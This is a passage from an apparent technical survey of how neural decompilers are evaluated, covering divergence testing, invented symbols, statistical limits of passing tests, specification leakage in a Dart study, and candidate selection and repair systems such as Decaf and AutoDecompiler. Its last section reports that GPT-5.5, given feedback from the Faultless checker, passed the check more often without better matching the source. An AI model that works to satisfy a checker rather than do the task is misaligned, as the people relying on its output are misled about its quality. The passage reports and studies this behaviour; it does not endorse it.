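These functions were hard for the classical tools because they use many types defined elsewhere in their projects. Only 30% of Ghidra's outputs compiled, compared with 64% of LLM4Decompile's, so LLM4Decompile matched the original more often overall (38% compared with 27%). Rewriting produced more working code here, but it also produced far more code that ran and was wrong. To find where the errors came from, Liu and colleagues added declarations for Ghidra's and Hex-Rays' placeholder types so that more of the pseudo-C would compile, leaving the functions themselves unchanged. The refinement systems had 114 divergences or missing crashes in total. The pseudo-C had already diverged in 27 of these cases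 and had matched the original in 71. It still did not compile in the other 16, so the source of those errors is unknown.

### From visible placeholders to invented symbols

Of Ghidra's compilation failures, 43% involved a placeholder such as `undefined4` or a name beginning with `DAT_`, which marks unidentified data. But these placeholders show the reader where information is missing.

Most neural decompilers replace the placeholders in their input with something that looks like ordinary C. LLM4Decompile and SK2Decompile removed about 98% of these placeholders. Some of the replacement names and types are invented symbols. Among the failed outputs of the specially trained systems, 42% to 72% failed on an invented symbol.

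An invented symbol that does compile can be worse. Ghidra's pseudo-C for the socket function reads a number four bytes past an address. Suppose a model rewrites this as `c->id` and supplies the following type:

```c
struct connection {
    void *owner;       /* bytes 0 to 7 */
    unsigned int id;   /* bytes 8 to 11 */
};
```

The code compiles and is easy to read, but a pointer takes up eight bytes on a 64-bit machine, so `c->id` reads the number at byte 8 instead of byte 4. The pseudo-C had the right address, and the rewrite replaced it with a plausible field in the wrong place.

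Among compiled outputs for the GitHub functions, 53% of those with an invented field, type or function diverged, compared with 20% of those without one. For the vulnerable functions, the shares were 59% and 31%. The difference remained when Liu and colleagues compared functions of similar length.

This is an association, and invented symbols may not cause all the extra divergences. A function with many unfamiliar structures gives a model more chances to invent names, but it is also harder to translate correctly for other reasons, and length is only a rough measure of that difficulty. The definition of an invented symbol is also broad. In a manual check of 60 flagged outputs, only 12% of the invented symbols stood for things that did not exist in the original. The others were new names or substitutes for real things, such as a standard library function in place of the project's own version.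 A new name alone is harmless, but a substitute function may handle errors differently. To show that inventions cause divergences, researchers would have to correct the invented symbols one at a time and check whether the code then behaved like the original.

Benchmarks miss much of the problem because their functions mostly take plain numbers and arrays, which leave little room for inventing fields. At most 2% of benchmark outputs contained an invented field, compared with 56% to 72% of outputs for the vulnerable functions from SK2Decompile, Nova and end-to-end GLM-5.2.

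### A more cautious editor

DeGPT-Qwen, which runs the DeGPT system on a Qwen language model, makes far fewer changes. *DeGPT* (Hu, Liang and Chen, 2024) divides the work among three roles. A referee prompts the language model to judge whether the pseudo-C needs simpler structure, better variable names or comments. An advisor then prompts it for the edits, one kind at a time. An operator checks whether each edit changes what the code does and rejects it if so. To check, it compares how the original and edited snippets alter variables that the rest of the program can see.

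In the original experiments, 21.9% of the model's responses about simplifying the code were harmful. The check caught 85% of these, so about 3% of all such responses would have been harmful and undetected.

DeGPT-Qwen removed only 16% of Ghidra's placeholders and invented almost no fields, types or functions. On GitHub, 7% of its compiled outputs diverged, compared with 31% for LLM4Decompile and 10% for the refinement version of GLM-5.2, which removed 40% of the placeholders. DeGPT-Qwen's outputs kept every crash in the vulnerable functions, and eight of its nine divergences on those functions were already in Ghidra's pseudo-C.

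The drawback of DeGPT's caution is that its output compiled no more often than Ghidra's. But caution need not make the code less readable. In Kohli and colleagues' comparison, DeGPT's readability gain over Ghidra was about three times LLM4Decompile's. That comparison used a different language model, but it suggests that comments, clearer names and modest simplification can give readers much of what they want while leaving the uncertain parts visible.

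### What a run of passing tests can show

Statistics gives a limit on what anyone can conclude from tests alone. Suppose a decompiled function disagrees with the original on a fraction *q* of the inputs it will meet in use. If a test is a random draw from those inputs, the function passes it with probability 1 − *q*. It passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To find the largest *q* that is still reasonably compatible with *n* passes, set this probability to 5%:

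(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Tests passed, with no failures | 95% upper bound on disagreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For larger *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*. The 26% bound for ten random tests means that if the true rate of disagreement were higher, all ten would pass less than 5% of the time. The probability that a particular function's rate is below 26% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how reliable the decompiler is in general.

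Engineers use the same formula for systems that must not fail. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that the computer-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand. Ten tests of a decompiled function are very weak evidence by comparison.

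The formula holds only if the tests resemble real use. The code for `decode6` passed ten tests, which gives a bound of 26%, yet it disagreed with the original on 30% and 34% of the generated inputs. The shipped tests and the generated inputs came from different sources, so a bound from one set may not hold for the other.

Bishop and Povyakalo calculated how much such a mismatch can matter. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of input, which gives a bound of 0.1%. One kind is expected to be so rare that it gets only six of the tests. If it turns out to make up about 10% of real inputs, the bound rises to 4%. Passing 300 more tests of that kind would lower it to about 0.2%. If a kind of input has no tests at all, the function could fail on every input of that kind, however many other tests it passes. The overflow in the buffer check is an example.

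The tests must also be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, point out that the inputs on which software fails tend to cluster, so an evaluator may learn little more from ten small variations on one input than from a single test. Using the tests to choose among candidate programs also makes it more likely that a wrong program passes. SLaDe, for example, kept the first of five candidates to pass. If each of five independent wrong candidates has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 23%.

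Finding 100 matching inputs with Decompile-Diverge does not show that disagreement in real use is below 3%, because the fuzzer chooses each input partly based on what earlier ones reached. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme and Liyanage, 2021) calls the result adaptive bias. The probability of discovering a given error increases as the fuzzer runs, so estimates that assume a fixed random sample can be badly wrong. The 30% disagreement on `decode6` also does not estimate how often the code would fail for an ordinary user. The fuzzer deliberately looks for unusual paths, which helps it find differences but makes it worse at measuring how common they are.

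*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) estimates the chance that a fuzzer's next input will reach new code by counting the runs that reached some piece of code no other run reached. If 3 out of 100 runs did so, the chance is about 3%. For decompilation, this covers only part of the risk, because an input can produce a wrong result in code that the tests have already reached. In the buffer example, earlier tests had already accepted some requests and rejected others, so the overflow produces a wrong result without reaching a new line.

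Decompile-Diverge can also miss wrong behaviour because its fuzzer explores the original function and may never trigger a branch that the decompiler added. It also checks only a limited part of memory. Code must compile before it can diverge, so a system with many failed outputs, such as Nova on GitHub, has fewer opportunities to show wrong behaviour.

Refinement introduced at most 132 errors on GitHub. The true number may be lower, because 27 of the 132 counted come from functions whose pseudo-C did not compile and could not be checked. SLaDe scored close to zero on real projects largely because its software could not process functions that depend on a library's header files. GLM-5.2 did better than the specialised end-to-end systems, but it differs from them in size, training data and training objective, and Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of these differences.

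## The Dart study: scores raised by information supplied beside the binary

Decompile-Diverge found wrong code that passes its tests. A test score can also mislead when the code is right, if the model inferred it from something other than the binary. *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (Abualazm, AboElhassan and Wassal, July 2026, corrected September 2026) tested small language models on programs in Dart, the language of Google's Flutter toolkit for mobile apps. In the main experiment, a model solved 42 tasks when the prompt included descriptive names and 7 when it did not.

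### Benchmark and models

Developers compile Dart apps for release into optimised machine code with an ahead-of-time compiler. The main benchmark has 154 HumanEval problems ported to Dart, with a median of seven assertions each. When Abualazm and colleagues ran the reference solutions, 12 failed their own tests. They also found defects in four tasks, three of which were among those 12. Excluding these 13 tasks left a clean set of 141.

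The Dart study fine-tuned three open models, with 4 or 8 billion weights, separately on two training sets. One set had 1,194 pairs of assembly and Dart source, most of them written by language models. The other combined 246 Dart pairs with 754 in Swift, a similar language from Apple. All of these systems used the end-to-end design.

### Three metrics that can disagree

*CodeBLEU* measures how closely the output resembles the original source. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, define it as a weighted sum of four scores, which count equally in their worked examples:

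CodeBLEU = ¼ (*B* + *B*_w + *M*_tree + *M*_flow)

*B* is BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared sequences of tokens. *B*_w gives extra weight to keywords such as `return`. *M*_tree is the share of the original's syntax subtrees that also occur in the output, and *M*_flow is the share of its data-flow links, which record where each variable's value comes from. In one published example, a function that returns `x` instead of `y` still scores 95.47 out of 100 for BLEU and 100 for the syntax tree, and only the data-flow score can register the error.

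*compile@k* is the share of tasks for which at least one of *k* attempts compiles. In the Dart study, each attempt had to compile together with the tests, so it needed the right function name, parameters and return type.

*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes every test. If *c* of *n* attempts pass, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it for each task as

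pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the probability that all *k* chosen attempts fail. With one success in ten attempts, pass@1 is 10%, pass@5 is 50% and pass@10 is 100%. pass@1 is essentially re-executability. pass@10 is more generous, because an analyst with an unfamiliar binary has no tests for picking out the one correct attempt.

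Suppose the original function counts the numbers above a limit:

```dart
int countAbove(List<int> xs, int limit) {
  int n = 0;
  for (final x in xs) {
    if (x > limit) n++;
  }
  return n;
}
```

A model makes three attempts, and one of the tests includes a number equal to the limit.

| Attempt | Similarity | Compiles with the tests | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, with `>=` instead of `>` | Very high | Yes | No |
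| The original, renamed `countOver` | Very high | No | No |
| `int countAbove(List<int> xs, int limit) => xs.where((x) => x > limit).length;` | Low | Yes | Yes |

The only correct attempt looks least like the original. Here compile@1 is 67% and pass@1 is 33%, but both reach 100% at *k* = 3.

Abualazm and colleagues scored the same outputs on all three metrics to see how often this happens. They used a version of Qwen3-8B with an encoder, an extra network that converts a graph of the machine code into vectors for the language model. They trained it three times and took ten attempts at each of the 141 clean tasks. At least one attempt compiled for 98.6% of the tasks, but at least one passed for only 26% to 32%. Of the attempts that compiled, 21% to 23% passed.

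CodeBLEU was a little more informative than compilation. Its rank correlation with pass@10 was between 0.22 and 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The correlation for compile@10 was at most 0.08, partly because nearly every task compiled. A solved task had a higher CodeBLEU score than an unsolved one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Chen and colleagues found the same problem with BLEU in 2021, when wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

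### What fine-tuning changed

The columns below cover different sets of functions: 73 for CodeBLEU, 126 for compilation and 154 for the tests.

| Model | Fine-tuning | CodeBLEU | compile@5 | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.658 | 71.4% | 3.3% | 12.3% |
| | Dart | 0.723 | 69.8% | 4.0% | 16.2% |
| | Dart and Swift | 0.679 | 39.7% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | None | 0.671 | 62.7% | 3.9% | 14.3% |
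| | Dart | 0.722 | 82.5% | 3.1% | 12.3% |
| | Dart and Swift | 0.692 | 74.6% | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.767 | 60.3% | 6.4% | 18.2% |
| | Dart | 0.746 | 61.1% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| | Dart and Swift | 0.735 | 55.6% | 1.1% | 5.8% |

Fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B much worse at passing tests. After a correction for 18 comparisons, the changes in the other two models were too small to distinguish from chance. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B on Dart raised its CodeBLEU score and compilation rate but not its pass rate.

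In an earlier, shorter report, *LLMs as Idiomatic Decompilers*, Abualazm and Abo Elhassan (2026) used only CodeBLEU and compilation to evaluate models. They concluded that their 4-billion-weight Dart model came close to one about 120 times larger, scoring 71.3 on CodeBLEU against 73.1. When they later ran tests, the small model passed on 4.0% of attempts, barely more than before fine-tuning. Qwen3-Max, a much larger general model, passed on 18.4%.

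The September version also withdrew two explanations given in July. The first was that Swift examples interfered with learning Dart. The Swift code was unoptimised and the Dart code optimised, so the language may not have been the cause. The second was that the models hit a "capability cliff" at 200 instructions. No model solved a task with 200 or more instructions, but there were only 15 such tasks. The results also don't show that fine-tuning is useless for decompilation. The researchers trained each model only once, on about a thousand pairs, whereas LLM4Decompile learned from millions.

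### A function name can act as a specification

Before any training on decompilation, Qwen3-8B solved 18% of the tasks within ten attempts. Its prompt contained the assembly and the function's original signature. Given `bool isPalindrome(String text)`, a model can write a correct function without using the assembly. Abualazm and colleagues call this *specification leakage*.

The Dart study measured this effect with one trained version of the encoder model, keeping its weights and the machine instructions fixed while changing the accompanying information. The second condition below replaced the function name with `fn0`, gave the parameters neutral names, and removed helper names and the source file's path, but kept the number and types of the parameters. The third condition also removed the types.

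| Supplied with the binary | Tasks solved in ten attempts | pass@1 | Attempts that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names and types | 42 of 154 | 17.7% | 77.1% |
| Neutral names and types | 7 of 154 | 0.7% | 84.6% |
| `fn0` only | 0 of 154 | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Without the descriptive names, the model failed 35 tasks it had solved with them and solved no new ones, although its compilation rate rose. The count was still 35 when the researchers excluded the defective tasks. However, they ran the comparison only once, and the neutral prompts differed from those in the model's training data, which may account for part of the drop.

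In a separate test, a pretrained model with no training on Dart decompilation received only the descriptive signature, without the binary, and solved 36 of the 154 tasks. Three fine-tuned systems that received the binary were not detectably better. They differed from the pretrained model in training as well as input, so the comparison cannot isolate what the binary contributed.

The model may have recalled a published HumanEval solution or worked out a new one from the name. Testing with misleading names could help separate the name's influence from the code's. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave functions the names of unrelated code without changing what the functions did. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, often followed the misleading names. These are older models, but the result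 suggests that a name can influence a model more than the code does.

Abualazm and colleagues also examined six published test set-ups for neural decompilers. None included a run without names or a run with only the signature. LLM4Decompile's HumanEval test called every function `func0`, so descriptive function names cannot explain its scores on that test. Its tests on ExeBench and GitHub code kept the original names.

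The researchers found a more direct leak in their own older experiments. A program that built the prompts had copied up to ten lines of each task's tests into the prompt. For 133 of the 154 tasks, the prompt contained the whole test suite. When a prompt was too long, the software cut the assembly and kept the tests. The researchers withdrew every result this might have affected.

### Scrambling the machine code

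If a model uses the machine code, damaging that code should lower its score. Abualazm and colleagues tested this on the encoder model by either shuffling the instructions within each function or replacing them with the code of a different task, while leaving the descriptive names in place.

| Machine code supplied | Tasks solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Correct | 37 of 154 |
| Instructions shuffled | 41 of 154 |
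| Another task's code | 42 of 154 |

The score did not fall in either case. The small increases are within the range of chance, and an earlier run with the correct code had also solved 42. These scores therefore provide no evidence that the model used the instructions when the prompt included descriptive names. They do not prove that it ignored them, since this was one run. When loading the model, the software also reported 602 missing entries but did not record which ones, so a loading fault is possible.

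The researchers repeated the test with only `fn0` in the prompt, but the model solved nothing even with the correct code, so scrambling the code could not lower its score. They have not yet run the most useful version, which would scramble the code in the condition with neutral names and types, where the model solved seven tasks.

A different model and benchmark gave some evidence that the binary can help. The benchmark had 174 Dart tasks, most of them written by language models, and the prompts contained no descriptive names. The model received the assembly as text, along with a control-flow graph and the function's numeric and string constants. The table gives the average number of tasks per run, with ten attempts at each.

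| Input | Compiled | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 125.8 | 5.0 |
| Binary and types | 168.0 | 10.3 |
| Types without the binary | 173.5 | 4.0 |
| Another task's code, with the right constants | 117.2 | 5.0 |
| Binary without constants | 124.2 | 2.6 |

With the types supplied, removing the binary cut the number of solved tasks from about ten to four, although almost everything still compiled. That figure comes from only two runs, and the model had not been trained to work with an empty input. Swapping the instructions but keeping the constants made no difference on average, so the constants may have supplied much of the useful information. However, removing them did not lower the score by more than chance could explain.

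### Different runs solve different tasks

Language models choose tokens partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Abualazm and colleagues ran the basic version on the 174 tasks five times, changing only the random seed. It solved 6, 6, 6, 4 and 2 tasks. It solved 15 different tasks at least once, but only one of them in all five runs. With types supplied, the totals were steadier, at about ten per run, but of the 24 different tasks solved at least once, only 4 were solved in all five. A list of functions that a new decompiler has learned to handle may therefore mostly reflect luck if it comes from one run.

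Five runs are also too few to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance with the researchers' test. If two versions were equally good, each paired run would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of all five favouring the same version would be 2/2⁵, or 6.25%. With a sixth run, the chance falls to 3.1%. The version with types won all six, but the researchers added the sixth run after seeing the first five, so they treat the result only as supporting evidence.

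### Withholding the input as a general control

The same control works for any neural decompiler. An evaluator keeps the prompt and tests fixed, then removes the binary, scrambles it or replaces it with another program's. If the score stays the same, it is not evidence that the model can read binaries. A drop is harder to interpret when the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Using another program's real binary reduces that problem.

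Scrambling must also destroy the information it is meant to remove. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) tested whether models need the placeholders in Ghidra's pseudo-C to recover good names. The first version of the scrambling replaced each placeholder with the same substitute throughout the function. This kept every link between a variable's uses, so a reader could still follow the program. The corrected version drew a new placeholder at each occurrence and kept only 28% of the links, about as many as expected by chance.

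Claude Sonnet 5 then recovered names about as well from the scrambled code as from the intact code. On 20 functions written after the study plan was fixed, which the model could not have memorised, its names beat chance by 0.072 on a similarity scale. Scrambling changed the score by 0.001 (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.034 to 0.030). Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the same result. Asjad's result therefore rules out a large contribution from the placeholders. However, the scrambling left the operations and loops unchanged, and a model can guess the name `count` from code that keeps adding one, so the models may still have analysed the rest of the code.

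Researchers in other fields have used similar controls for years. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, found that models given a passage but no question scored above 50% on 14 of 20 tasks in one reading benchmark. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models kept more than half of their accuracy on visual benchmarks when the images were removed.

When models read network weights in experiments, labelled inputs can reveal the task, and shuffled weights can serve as a control. The closest precedent for these experiments comes from interpretability. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that use one language model to describe another's activations, the values it computes while processing a text. On questions about facts related to the text, the better method averaged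 64% with Llama 3, and the same model scored 64% when it received the text and no activations. With Ministral, the method scored 61% and the text alone 68%.

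## Decaf and related systems: checking, repairing and choosing among outputs

An analyst who decompiles a program without its source code can still check the result against the binary. The analyst can recompile the decompiled code and compare the resulting machine code with the original, or run both on the same inputs. Several systems from 2026 automate such checks. Some generate many candidates and pick one, and others repair a single draft.

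### Searching with Decaf

Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026), in *Decaf*, describe a search in five steps:

1. Ghidra turns the binary into pseudo-C.
2. A language model with 22 billion weights, which the researchers trained further from LLM4Decompile, writes 32 candidate programs.
3. A compiler, ideally the one that produced the binary, compiles each candidate. Decaf discards those that fail.
4. If a candidate compiles to the same bytes as the original function, Decaf returns it.
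5. Otherwise a second language model, the reranker, compares each candidate's assembly with the original's, and Decaf returns the candidate with the highest score.

The researchers trained the reranker on pairs of functions that they had labelled as equivalent or not by running tests. Decaf needs tests to train the reranker, but not to decompile a new binary.

One function in the paper splits a number into two factors that are as close together as possible, such as 12 into 4 and 3, or 10 into 5 and 2. A wrong candidate stops at the first number whose square exceeds the input, which is correct for 12 but gives 4 and 2 for 10. Counting differing bytes could not separate this candidate from a correct one, because both differed from the original by the same number. The reranker scored the correct one at 85.8% and the wrong one at 68.1%. Unlike the original, the wrong candidate does not divide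 inside its loop.

The table gives results for stripped ExeBench functions compiled at O2.

| Method | Passes the tests | Identical bytes |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.1% | 38.0% |
| 32 candidates, most probable one | 64.2% | 40.3% |
| 32 candidates, closest bytes | 81.1% | 70.9% |
| 32 candidates, full Decaf method | 83.9% | 70.9% |
| 32 candidates, perfect choice | 88.3% | 70.9% |

The same search raised the original LLM4Decompile from 24.0% to 73.5%, so even a weak decompiler often produces a correct program in at least one of its 32 attempts.

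Ghidra's own output is a more demanding comparison. Shypula and colleagues raised its pass rate from 34.2% to 80.3% with a script that exports the declarations its pseudo-C needs. A single attempt by Decaf's model was therefore correct much less often than the pseudo-C it started from, and with search it was correct only slightly more often. Decaf's main advantage is that its code looks more like the source, with a normalised edit distance of 55.5% compared with 70.7% for Ghidra (lower is closer).

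Many errors remain in Decaf's output. In a separate test, the researchers decompiled functions with known flaws that the analysis tool CodeQL could detect in the source. CodeQL found only 17.6% of the flaws in Decaf's output, compared with 0.8% in Ghidra's.

### Recompiling to identical bytes

Comparing bytes is the strongest check available for a binary. If the decompiled function compiles to the same machine code as the original, the two behave the same on every input, including those no test covers. Analysts can also use the check to decide which outputs to trust. Assuming every function with identical bytes also passed its tests, only about 45% of Decaf's other outputs passed.

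The check requires the original compiler and settings. Researchers can often infer these from the binary or try several combinations, but a wrong guess can lower the pass rate. When Shypula and colleagues recompiled candidates with Clang instead of GCC, they found no identical matches, and the pass rate fell from 83.9% to 70.5%. On unstripped functions from another part of ExeBench, the reranker then did worse than a single attempt, choosing correct code in 42.7% of cases compared with 47.5%.

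Many correct programs also fail the check because they express the same logic differently. Matches were more common at O2 than at O0 (70.9% compared with 56.8%), the same pattern as in Kohli and colleagues' results for SK2Decompile. Decaf also ignores the bytes that a linker fills in later, such as the addresses of functions and global variables, so a candidate that calls the wrong function could still match.

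Comparing bytes also cannot confirm names or every type. A structure of two integers and an array of two integers can compile to the same code, and an invented name does not change that code. For neural networks, the closest equivalent would be to recompile a RASP program with Tracr and compare the resulting weights with the original ones. This could work for constructed weights, but learned weights did not come from a compiler that could be rerun.

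### How often the correct candidate is not chosen

Decaf lost 4.4 percentage points by choosing wrong candidates. The loss can be much larger when there is no recompiled binary to compare. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) left LLM4Decompile unchanged, generated 100 candidates for each function and compared ways of choosing among those that compiled.

They first measured how close the model comes to the original source at each step. Names and keywords were the hardest to predict. Given the original preceding tokens, the model ranked the correct next token first in 84.5% of positions and among its top five in 95.6%. Sampling can therefore often recover from a wrong first choice, but someone still has to recognise the good result.

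Of the methods that needed no tests, picking the candidate with the lowest *perplexity* usually worked best. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so it can be computed from the model's own probabilities alone. In the earlier example, three tokens had losses of 0.11, 0.69 and 0.01, which average 0.27, so the perplexity is *e*^0.27, or about 1.3.

| Input and benchmark | Random choice | Lowest perplexity | Best test results | Perfect choice |
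|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-C, HumanEval | 68.2% | 73.3% | 70.8% | 92.7% |
| Assembly, HumanEval | 47.0% | 55.0% | 51.8% | 80.4% |
| Pseudo-C, ExeBench | 69.5% | 70.4% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| Assembly, ExeBench | 59.4% | 65.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% |

When the system used perplexity to choose among candidates, it chose a wrong one for 11% to 25% of functions even though a correct one was available. On HumanEval assembly, this happened for almost a third of the functions for which the model had produced a correct candidate. Choosing by similarity to the input worked no better. On HumanEval pseudo-C, all ten measures of similarity to Ghidra's output did worse than a random choice.

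The near-perfect ExeBench scores in the fourth column come from running the candidates on the benchmark's own assertions and keeping the one that satisfied the most. The chosen candidate was then graded on the same assertions, as with SLaDe. Mächtle and colleagues acknowledge that analysts rarely have such tests. On HumanEval, the method fell well short of perfect selection, which is odd for a selector with access to the assertions. The researchers suggest that HumanEval's simpler functions make the test results less informative.

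Better selection cannot help when none of the model's candidates is usable. The table leaves out functions for which no candidate compiled, including 572 of the 1,000 ExeBench functions in assembly form. If those 572 count as failures, always choosing the best candidate would have solved only about 32% of the 1,000.

### Obfuscated binaries

Tan and colleagues found that control-flow flattening cut LLM4Decompile's pass rate to about 5%. Mächtle and colleagues later studied the problem using 362,647 obfuscated ExeBench functions. Their obfuscation methods were flattening, flattening combined with splitting the code into smaller blocks, adding fake branches, and replacing simple instructions with longer equivalents. They trained LLM4Decompile on part of this collection and tested it on 1,000 functions from other projects.

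| Model | Lowest perplexity | Best test results |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4Decompile, unchanged | 58.1% | 79.5% |
| LLM4Decompile, trained on obfuscated code | 77.1% | 88.8% |

The 77.1% figure is more realistic, because the 88.8% again depends on the benchmark's tests. Training clearly helped, since both models were tested on the same functions.

The results are weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that selection lets the unchanged model handle obfuscation. They give no score for a single attempt on the obfuscated functions. And if functions with no compilable candidate count as failures, the same model and selector solved about 54% of the ordinary ExeBench functions, compared with 58.1% of the obfuscated ones. Obfuscation is unlikely to have made decompilation easier, so the obfuscated set probably contains simpler functions.

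In a case study on Mirai, malware that infects internet-connected devices, the trained model still made an error when decompiling a function that decrypts entries in a table of hidden strings. Its version scored 27.0 on CodeBLEU for similarity to the leaked source, compared with 20.1 for the unchanged model and 11.3 for Ghidra. But it reads each string's length from the start of the table entry and the text from the bytes that follow. In Ghidra's pseudo-C, the entry starts with a pointer to the text and the length comes eight bytes later, so the trained model's code would alter the wrong bytes on the real table.

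### Revising after an error

A system can also show the model what went wrong and ask for another version, instead of choosing among finished programs. In *AutoDecompiler*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to revise its output in this way, starting from either assembly or pseudo-C. The model writes a function, and the system compiles it and runs it on inputs with known outputs. If something fails, the system adds the compiler error, crash report or failed test to the prompt. It stops when all the tests pass or after three versions.

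In one example, the original function returns the array 3, 5, 7 for the input 3. The first version computed each element after the first as `(i + 1) * 2 + size`, which gives 3, 7, 9. Given the expected and actual outputs, the model changed the expression to `i * 2 + a1`, where `a1` is the new name for `size`, and the code passed.

The model learned to revise through reinforcement learning on 10,000 functions. Each version earns the reward

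*r* = 0.5*V* + *E* + 0.3*S* + 0.2*D*.

*V* is 1 for a valid C function and −1 otherwise. *E* is −1 if the code does not compile, −0.6 if it crashes, −0.3 if it gives a wrong output and 1 if it passes every test. *S* and *D* are the shares of the source's syntax subtrees and data-flow links that the code reproduces. The socket function with `!=` in place of `==` got full marks under SK2Decompile's structure reward, but here one failed test would lower its score by 1.3 points. The reward for the whole sequence depends mainly on the last version, with a penalty for revisions that make the code worse.

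The table gives re-executability for models with 6.7 billion weights that read pseudo-C.

| System | Versions allowed | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK2Decompile | 1 | 69.0% | 59.6% |
| Base model | 3 | 55.0% | 49.7% |
| After ordinary training on source code | 3 | 72.8% | 62.2% |
| After reinforcement learning (AutoDecompiler) | 3 | 94.1% | 64.8% |

The large gain on HumanEval is hard to interpret because some problems seem to be missing from the count, perhaps different ones for different models. AutoDecompiler scored 91.00% at O3, but 149 correct answers out of HumanEval's 164 problems would give 90.85%, and 150 would give 91.46%. On MBPP, reinforcement learning added only 2.5 percentage points.

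A comparison using DeepSeek-V4, a general model, better shows what repair adds without special training. Liu and colleagues ran the model once and then inside DecLLM, an earlier repair loop that also uses compiler and run-time errors. Re-executability rose from 72.0% to 83.5% on HumanEval and from 60.7% to 67.4% on MBPP, but an automatic readability score fell from 52 to 42 on HumanEval and from 56 to 42 on MBPP. Agent4Decompile had shown a similar trade-off.

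AutoDecompiler needs a compiler, declarations for whatever the function uses, and test inputs with their correct outputs. An analyst without the source could obtain the outputs by running the binary, if the binary is safe to run and the function can be called separately. The model also does much worse with unfamiliar tools. Its HumanEval score fell from 94.1% to 65.3% when Clang replaced GCC, and to 50.6% when Ghidra replaced IDA Pro.

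### Symbolic equivalence checking

Tests used for repair have the same gaps as tests used for grading. Symbolic execution can look for inputs that the tests missed. *D-Helix* (Zou, Khan and colleagues, 2024) applies it to classical decompilers. It repairs the decompiled code until it compiles, then compares symbolic models of the original and recompiled binaries. When it finds a difference, it adjusts the decompiler's rules to correct the error.

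Hu and colleagues also used the symbolic comparison that found the overflow in the buffer check to guide a language model's repairs. They started with programs that compiled but failed at least one of ten tests, and allowed one repair each. With feedback from the tests alone, 90.1% of the repaired programs passed all ten. Adding inputs from symbolic execution raised this to 93.3%, while adding inputs from fuzzing gave 90.7%.

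The difficulty is the number of paths. Ten independent yes-or-no branches allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, routes through a function, more than the 800 paths that Hu and colleagues' system explores. Each pass through a loop can add more. Their comparison finished without finding a difference for only 56.5% of 960 decompilation tasks. For 28% of the tasks on DecompileBench functions, the final program passed its tests but the comparison ran out of time. Extra time may not help much, since on ExeBench even an hour per function barely increased the share of code explored.

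The method also needs a model of everything the function interacts with. Hu and colleagues' version uses buffers of limited size, needs the function's argument types in advance, and would need extra work to handle code that depends on files, global state or several threads. For these reasons, researchers have mostly applied symbolic checks to single functions and treated an unfinished comparison as weak evidence.

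*Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing the neural decompiler's code with the classical decompiler's pseudo-C, neither of which has to compile. It handles loops by induction, so it doesn't have to follow every pass separately. It pairs each loop in one function with a loop in the other, assumes that their variables agree at the start of a pass, and tries to prove that they still agree at the end.

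On pairs of real functions that were equivalent by construction, Faultless proved equivalence for 51% at O0 and 43% at O2. It reached a verdict in under a second for 90% of the functions. In a separate test on ExeBench, it accepted 531 outputs, six of which failed their unit tests, one because the test was faulty. A proof from Faultless is therefore strong evidence of equivalence, but the lack of one is little evidence against it. Faultless can miss a proof when the compiler restructures loops, for example, because the loops may no longer pair up.

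### Satisfying the checker

A system that receives feedback from a checker may learn to pass the checks without producing better code. The most direct evidence comes from Dramko and colleagues, who gave GPT-5.5 pseudo-C to rewrite, checked the result against the pseudo-C with Faultless, and sent back the reason for any rejection up to three times. They then used Faultless to compare the final code with the original source, which they had not given the model.

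| Code | Accepted against pseudo-C | Accepted against source |
|---|---|---|
| O0, no feedback | 73.5% | 55.9% |
| O0, with feedback | 92.1% | 58.2% |
| O2, no feedback | 78.1% | 48.3% |
| O2, with feedback | 92.4% | 48.0% |

At O2, the checker's acceptance rate rose by 14 percentage points, but measured agreement with the source did not improve. Dramko and colleagues found that the feedback corrected some real mistakes, such as a missing function call, but GPT-5.5 often overcorrected by copying the pseudo-C more closely. This can satisfy the checker and preserve the behaviour, but it sacrifices the readability that the rewriting was meant to provide. Some improvement may also have gone undetected, because Faultless cannot prove every correct program equivalent to the source.

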